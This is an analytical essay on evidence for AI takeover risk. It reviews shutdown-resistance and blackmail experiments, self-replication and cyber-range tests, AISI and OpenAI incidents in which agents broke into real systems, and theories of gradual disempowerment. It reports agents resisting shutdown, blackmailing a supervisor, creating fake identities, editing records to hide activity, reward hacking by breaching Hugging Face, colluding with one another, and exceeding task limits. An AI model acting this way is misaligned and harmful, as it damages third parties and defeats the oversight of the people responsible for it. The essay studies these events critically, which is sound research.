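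The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, using six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, contain standard test tasks, and the third, SWE-chat, contains real developers' conversations with AI agents. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

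Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature tool, with 300 trials per model on each set of standard tasks. In a third test, they hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results, and the right response was to keep working.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, signature tool available | Did not stop, no signature tool | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
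| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared to resist shutdown nearly a quarter of the time without the tool, but stopped in every trial with it. Gemini appeared obedient in both conditions, but it also obeyed most of the fake shutdown instructions, so anyone able to put a line of text in a file could have halted its work. A low resistance score can therefore come from gullibility as well as from good behaviour.

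Doubt about the sender does not explain every refusal. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures to stop, or a little under 1 percent of all trials, came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one such case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. When told in another request that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

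The wording of the requests provides some evidence about motive. On SWE-chat, models resisted a plain request to stop work in 2.7 percent of trials, but resisted an overseer's order to halt and "terminate immediately" in only 0.4 percent. A machine trying to stay in existence should have resisted the second request more often, although that request also cited a human overseer's authority, which may have affected the result. On all three collections, models resisted least when the request said that the task had been cancelled, which left them with nothing to finish.

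Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score on this test by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. The test also covers only goals supplied in the prompt, not any that a model might have picked up in training. Each trial ended after the model's response to one request, so the test could not show whether a model that carried on would have ignored a second request or interfered with the off switch.

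### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for an AI agent deliberately harming the organisation it works for to reach its goal or avoid replacement. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the version Thorstad describes, the model could learn from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

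The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. In some versions, the firm's goals conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, but nobody planned to replace the model. In others, the firm planned to replace it with a model that had the same goal. Either pressure alone led some models to commit blackmail or leak documents, but the models almost never did so when neither pressure was present.

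The best evidence for something like self-preservation comes from the versions in which the replacement shared the model's assigned goal. A model that cared only about that goal would have had little reason to object to being replaced. Palisade's results are weaker evidence because shutdown would have left the problems unsolved, which gave a model reason to resist even if it cared only about its task.

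But the set-up was contrived. A real inbox holds thousands of messages, few of which would help anyone blackmail the person who can shut the model down. In the experiment, the model found the threat, the deadline and the secret together, and the researchers had made gentler options look unlikely to work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The study shows that models would resort to blackmail under this kind of pressure, but the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often the pressure arises.

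The set-up also resembles fiction. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off. A model that has learned to continue a text plausibly might blackmail the supervisor because that is what happens next in such a story. This explanation works less well for Palisade's maths problems, which have no plot. It fits the DeepMind result even worse, because resistance went away even though telling a model that a better machine will replace it makes the situation more like a film. A model that was only imitating a fictional villain would still do harm if it had access to real email.

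### Newer tests of self-preservation

Some researchers have since looked for self-preservation in less dramatic scenarios. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 test in which models judge whether a company should replace one piece of software with another. The researchers sometimes tell the model that it is the software already in use, and sometimes that it is the proposed replacement. An unbiased model would give the same answer in both cases. A model is biased in its own favour if it exaggerates the costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement.

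*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a small model choose between two words, KEEP and STOP, in invented shutdown situations, and tries to shift its choices by altering its internal activity. The paper treats KEEP as a response that looks like self-preservation, but cautions that it doesn't show the model has a motive to preserve itself. It also cites work by Yujin Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve another model. A model's concern for its own survival would not explain that behavior, though imitation of loyal fictional characters might.

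The goal of finishing a task explains most of the shutdown results better than self-preservation does. Models often mention the remaining work, they resist little when someone cancels it, and a clear instruction is enough to stop most of them from resisting. The blackmail study is the main exception and the least realistic of the experiments.

This explanation is consistent with instrumental convergence, the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown so they can complete their tasks. The experiments suggest the tendency is weak in present models, because a sentence or two in the prompt usually overcomes it. But an operator must remember to include those sentences, and a much more capable agent with a much longer task might give them less weight.

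### The skills needed for self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its set of 86 tasks, called RepliBench, covers four abilities: getting money and computers, stealing a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. AISI first used RepliBench on five leading models in 2025. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and steal weights from behind simple defences, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

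AI models' success rates on self-replication tests by the UK's AISI rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI says models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself unprompted.

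The tests are easier than real replication because AISI simulates services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can, and tests the parts of replication separately. AISI says that a model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate, but a model that passes all of them still might not manage the whole process. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each, a single attempt would succeed about 13 percent of the time.

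The 60 percent figure is also out of date, because it describes models from 2025. Later models are far better at the related skill of breaking into computers.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests that skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

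Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five.

AISI's shorter cyber tasks provide better evidence of a trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which is almost a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either rate predicted.

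AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

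AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks, and the models had no internet access. AISI also mistakenly started them further inside the network than intended, though without login details. This mistake makes the result weaker evidence about attackers who have to break in from outside. It matters less for the question of escape, because an AI trying to escape its developer would already be running on the developer's computers.

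However, the range had no alert defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, or proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Haigh also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so an escaped AI might find many easier targets than Zero Energy.

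### The Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI accidentally learned how capable agents might act when a task gives them a reason to exceed its limits. To compare two cyber ranges, it had seven models try to find protected data inside a simulated network, over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

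Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3 percent). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so Mythos 5's 17 actions are not independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

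AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally detect and block hacking attempts. The agents did not break out of AISI's own systems. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under these conditions.

Willison's objection explains how the agents were able to act, but not why they chose these actions. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain which uses of the internet were acceptable. AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to complete the task. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe no permitted solution existed, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task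 properly.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Models other than Mythos 5 also do this. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cyber tasks at least sometimes tried to cheat, which means taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal.

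### GPT-6 Astra in September

AISI next based a test on what it had learned from such incidents, this time with a simulated internet so that no real system was at risk. It again switched off the cyber classifiers. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In these supply-chain attacks, the attacker corrupts software that other people will later install. Astra invented people to deceive the simulated developers, and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly found a problem.

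The 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because AISI was looking for a known failure. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. An agent that knows the permitted methods have failed has more reason to try a forbidden one.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests suggest Astra could tell that the attacks needed approval. If a person had answered "no", that might have prevented many of the attacks, but perhaps not all, since Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions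 to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

All three models faced the same test, so comparing them is more informative than any single rate. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that Astra conducted unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. Greater skill at completing attacks may therefore not be the only difference between them, and more capable models are not automatically better at keeping to their instructions.

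### When a model suspects a test

In the blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It committed blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. It may also have reasoned more carefully in the runs where it recognized a test, so suspicion might not have caused the whole difference.

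If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests will make them look safer than they are. A hacking exercise could instead make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks it is attacking a simulation may see no reason to hold back. AISI considers awareness of being tested the main limitation of its September result. It also says its evidence is mixed on when the Mythos 5 agent understood in July that it was acting in the real world.

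It is hard to keep a capable agent from working out where it is. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment, and despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. OpenAI accepts that not seeing failures in its own tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

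To measure how obvious their shutdown test was, Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, slightly below the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. If models had been complying only because they recognised a test, they should have resisted most on SWE-chat. Their resistance rate there was 1.4 percent, between the rates for the two sets of standard tasks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. This is mildly reassuring, though the judges may notice different clues from the models under test, and the three collections differ in other ways.

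### Which steps towards a takeover the tests reach

The tests most strongly support the idea that an AI could escape. Present models can break into simulated company networks without help, and agents with internet access have gone beyond what their operators intended. But AISI gave its agents that access in July, and none of these results shows a model getting past a security team that is watching for it.

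There is much less evidence that a machine would want to seize power. The agents in the July and September tests broke rules to complete a task they had been given, and a model trying to find hidden data has no further use for other people's computers once it has found the data. A takeover would require an aim that human control obstructs for much longer. But the tests do show that an agent can begin deceiving people without any wish to rule them.

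Staying in operation is a separate problem for AI agents. The misbehaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI noticed it only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had left accounts for one another but no working copies of themselves, so ending the runs was enough to stop them.

None of these tests gave an AI weapons or control of vital infrastructure, and none set it against a state. The closest any agent came to recruiting people by persuasion was trying to win over one software maintainer, who refused.

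## Incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

Two weeks before AISI's agents tried to secretly add malicious code to a public project, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment largely to find out how the test was scored.

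This case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a long technical report and let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third came from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

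### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and ran the agents in environments with no direct connection to the internet.

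Many of the tasks seem to be impossible. The test's designers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break into 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. They were supposed to work alone, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server. Some agents with impossible tasks searched this server for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

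Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work to see whether they had used the right flaw. They spent the next few days trying to pass this check by deception, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

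### How the agents worked together

The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer divided the work among hundreds of other agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also invented rules for sharing files, claiming jobs and vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

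Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run early. It then agreed because it thought its chance of passing was already close to zero, and it called the sacrifice "rational".

An agent that valued its own survival would be expected to refuse to sacrifice itself. The sacrifices therefore fit the shutdown experiments, in which finishing the task explained the agents' behavior better than self-preservation did. But some of these agents gave up their own tasks to help other agents with theirs. OpenAI thinks this habit of improvised cooperation came from training its models to work in teams, where helping other agents is useful.

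### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained private files from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

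According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to its cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They reached little customer data. An account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) lists five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models.

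Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, according to a passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

The attack had begun to fade before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, and all eleven main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. After the lockout, some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen keys no longer worked, and at least two decided to wait.

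### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, largely with the help of its own AI, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Its monitoring had raised an alarm the day before because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used signing keys that earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all use of the research model behind most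 of the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared server, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Two days later, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests.

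Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that tried to. A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person.

### What the attack means for the reward-hacking argument

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the behavior was reward hacking under either explanation.

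The Lebowski theorem predicts that a machine able to hack its own reward will do so and lose interest in everything else. The OpenAI agents had an easy hack available from the first night, but they didn't trust it because they did not know how the scorer worked and could not inspect it. They therefore entered another company's systems in pursuit of the score.

A defender of the theorem could reply, perhaps correctly, that the agents would have stopped once they were sure of their score. The agent that had delegated so much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others found no link between its servers and the test. A superintelligence might also understand its reward well enough to go straight to it. But the agents had already taken Hugging Face's keys and code by the time they learned that these were useless to them. A reward-seeking machine is harmless only if it can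 get its reward without using anything that belongs to other people, and developers have good reason to keep the scoring out of its reach.

Training seems to have made the problem worse. In one earlier exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to rebuild a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. OpenAI had rewarded persistence and sometimes cheating, though nobody had set out to build a model that breaks into other people's computers.

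### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. By mid-October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026).

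In Australia, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files, but that nobody found patient records among them. OpenAI apologised.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced further cases on 15 October. AI companies had told it that their models had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records that included personal data, mostly by using passwords and keys that people had left exposed. A government official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance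 firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). One victim did back-office work for an American company whose data the agents had been given to work with. The official considered the damage relatively limited.

Other attacks are evidence of skill but not of a machine escaping control, because an agent may break into a company on its operator's instructions. CERT-In also found criminals using AI agents to break into Indian companies for money, which cut the time from first entry to damage from days to hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reached Anthropic through another supplier's software. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its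 cloud credentials, and that related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

The table compares the cases from tests, and the Medicare case, with the five steps of the Skynet scenario.

| Step | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare website | Indian organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A passing score | Apparently the test task | Unclear | Apparently the assigned task |
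| Getting loose | Broke out of a sealed test | Reached real systems from misconfigured tests | Got past the site's controls | Went beyond the limits of their tasks |
| Staying in operation | Left keys that later agents used, but no known copies of the model | Software package ran on 15 systems, but no known copies of the model | No known copies | Used the same exposed key more than once, but no known copies |
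| Gaining means of force | No | No | No | No |
| Prevailing against resistance | No, Hugging Face locked them out | No known contest | No known contest | No contest, because the victims noticed nothing |

The Hugging Face agents ran commands on other companies' computers, but the models that directed them stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Once OpenAI knew it had to act, it could therefore end the whole episode by shutting down its own machines.

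### Warning sign or badly run test

Some people see the breach as an early case of the behaviour that researchers have long feared. Kellman and Bahr report that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, called it the "first true AI safety incident". The agents gained unauthorised access, hid their actions from automated checks, and recruited one another. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

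Others blame the people who ran the tests. OpenAI gave persistent hacking agents impossible tasks, removed their safeguards and connected them all to a server that agents had already broken into. Its report calls this a rare combination of events. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the attacker's speed and independence were new, and that its moves were familiar. It recommends measures that security specialists have urged for years, such as isolating programs and limiting what each password can open.

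Moshe Vardi told CBS News that AI lacks common sense, so an AI asked to collect data might break into websites to get it. This may well explain some of the smaller cases, in which an agent found an exposed password and used it.

The Hugging Face agents often wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task. One reasoned that its user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. The agents seem to have understood the limits and given them too little weight. They were not taking their instructions too literally, since the instructions explicitly ruled out other methods.

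The two readings are compatible. Mistakes by OpenAI's staff explain how the agents got the chance to attack, and the agents' training helps to explain why so many took it. Better tests would remove many such chances. OpenAI reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get, though these experiments were preliminary and the result may not hold elsewhere. Even if it does, people may run millions of agents, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still produce 100 failures for every million agents.

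Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. He compares the breach to the Morris Worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers after a student released it in 1988. The student also said he had meant no harm, but a court convicted him. Schneier adds that the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. By making this comparison, he treats the company as responsible, which makes sense whichever reading is right.

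### The likeness to Skynet

Within days, newspapers compared the attack to *The Terminator*. Kellman and Bahr open their article by saying that the film's director, James Cameron, did warn us, and they quote him as saying in 2024 that "the Skynet problem" is real. As in the film, a program got out of its makers' control, spread through other people's computers and coordinated its actions without a leader whose removal would obviously have ended the attack.

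The agents' motives were very different from Skynet's. Skynet regards people as a threat and attacks because its operators try to switch it off. The OpenAI agents were trying to deceive a marking program and took hardly any interest in people. Some risked their own runs for the sake of an experiment. The agents did not retaliate when Hugging Face locked them out.

The July agents also had no weapons, whereas the government armed Skynet. Kellman and Bahr see a closer parallel in the software that armed forces already use to choose targets. Israel's Lavender system, for example, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, though the Israeli military says analysts check its suggestions. Cameron has called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger. An agent with the same motives as those in July would be far more dangerous inside a targeting system, even if it were only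 trying to get a better score.

### What case reports leave open

Nobody can work out from these cases how often agents behave this way. The 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 1.4 percent if it launched 50,000. Yet more than 90 percent of those already on the message board joined in. The rate depends on whether an agent has an impossible task, plenty of time and other agents around it, and nobody knows how common that combination is elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover the second question.

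Cases that nobody detected are missing. None of the Indian organisations noticed the agents in their systems. They learned of the intrusions only because AI companies searched their own records and reported what they found. A company that discloses four cases after a thorough search may be safer than one that discloses none because it never looked.

Even the records of a known case can be unreliable. In about 7 percent of the agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent had faked the record of a command, though the fakes they found were small and obvious tests. The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. About 5 percent of the attackers were instances of that same model, and the researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. They found no sign that it had lied to them but are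 not confident that they would have caught it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

A far more capable system might have recognised that the flag was enough, submitted it and stayed out of Hugging Face, or it might have entered, learned what it wanted and left without setting off an alarm. The agents in July crashed a server, left their messages where investigators could read them and misunderstood the test they were trying to beat. People know so much about them partly because of these mistakes.

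## Theories of how AI could gain power through the economy and the state

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days because the company noticed an intrusion. If people instead kept giving an AI system more power, there would be no intrusion to detect. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, which differ mainly in who ends up with the power.

### Four possible holders of the power

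Suppose a country's ministries let an AI system draft their laws, and after twenty years no official can draft one without it. Then the laws start to work against most citizens. The AI may be writing them to serve its own aims. The company that owns it may have trained it to protect the company's profits. The president may have ordered it to keep his party in office. Or nobody may have intended the change. The system may write whatever does well on the ministries' performance targets, and officials may no longer understand the laws well enough to correct them.

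Citizens might be unable to tell for years whether power lies with the AI system, the president, a company or no one in particular, but each case needs a different remedy. Retraining the system could help if it has its own aims, but not if the president can have the retraining reversed the next day. If a company holds the power, a competition authority can break it up. If no one in particular does, there is nobody to prosecute or vote out, and the ministries have to relearn a skill they have lost.

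Only an AI with its own aims, or a change that nobody directs, could lead to AI takeover. A company or president directing an AI can still overrule it, so those two cases count as power concentration instead.

### Why institutions need people

In the theory of gradual disempowerment, no one in particular needs to hold the power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Leaders have a reason to treat these people tolerably even when no law requires it, because people who are treated badly enough withdraw their work, money or loyalty.

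In 1893, Belgian workers, most of whom could not vote, went on strike. Within about a week, parliament agreed to give every man over 25 a vote, though some men got two or three. The strike would have achieved much less if machines had been doing the strikers' work, such as digging coal.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make employers and governments less dependent on people. Employers replace some of their staff because AI is cheaper or better, and because their competitors are doing the same. Governments replace clerks, and later perhaps soldiers. People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants them to and every AI does exactly what its user asks. Each replacement removes someone whose refusal to cooperate would have mattered, so those in charge have less reason to care what people think, even though people can still vote.

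*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the idea to *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. Christiano worried that AI would become much better at improving what people can measure than at achieving what they want. An AI that advises a police force, for example, could lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. If the second is easier, the figures will improve while the streets become more dangerous, and officials who rely on the figures will see no reason to change course.

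Kulveit and colleagues point to some evidence from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from oil or other resources and so need their citizens less. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services, but they cannot vote out their ruler. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. However, Norway's government still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work and serve in the army, so it has never reached the point the theory describes, where a government no longer needs its people.

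### A country where wages fall

Kulveit and colleagues put workers' share of American national income at about 60 percent. A hypothetical country starts with that share and a national income of 100, and AI then takes over so much work that wages fall to 20 percent of income. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and owners' income, such as profits and rent, at 15 percent.

| | Before | After, same-sized economy | After, economy twice as large |
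|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Tax from owners | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total tax revenue | 24 | 18 | 36 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% | 33% |

If the economy stays the same size, revenue falls by a quarter. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on owners from 15 to 22.5 percent. If AI also doubles the size of the economy, revenue rises by half at the old tax rates, even though total wages fall by a third. The main danger is therefore that the government would have less financial reason to look after workers, rather than that it would run out of money. In both cases, the share of revenue that comes from wages falls from three quarters to one third, so a government that neglected its workers would put much less of its income at risk.

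Workers would also lose bargaining power with their employers. If a general strike stopped half of the owners' income before automation but only a tenth afterward, their losses, at an annual rate, would fall from 20 out of 40 to 8 out of 80. Owners who would have had a strong reason to settle before automation could then wait until the strikers ran out of savings.

The wage share is only a rough guide to workers' bargaining power. Even if wages were a small share of income, the engineers who keep the power stations running could bring the country to a halt on their own. But this would protect other people only if the engineers chose to strike for them, and employers would have an especially strong reason to automate the engineers' jobs next.

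### How losses in one area spread

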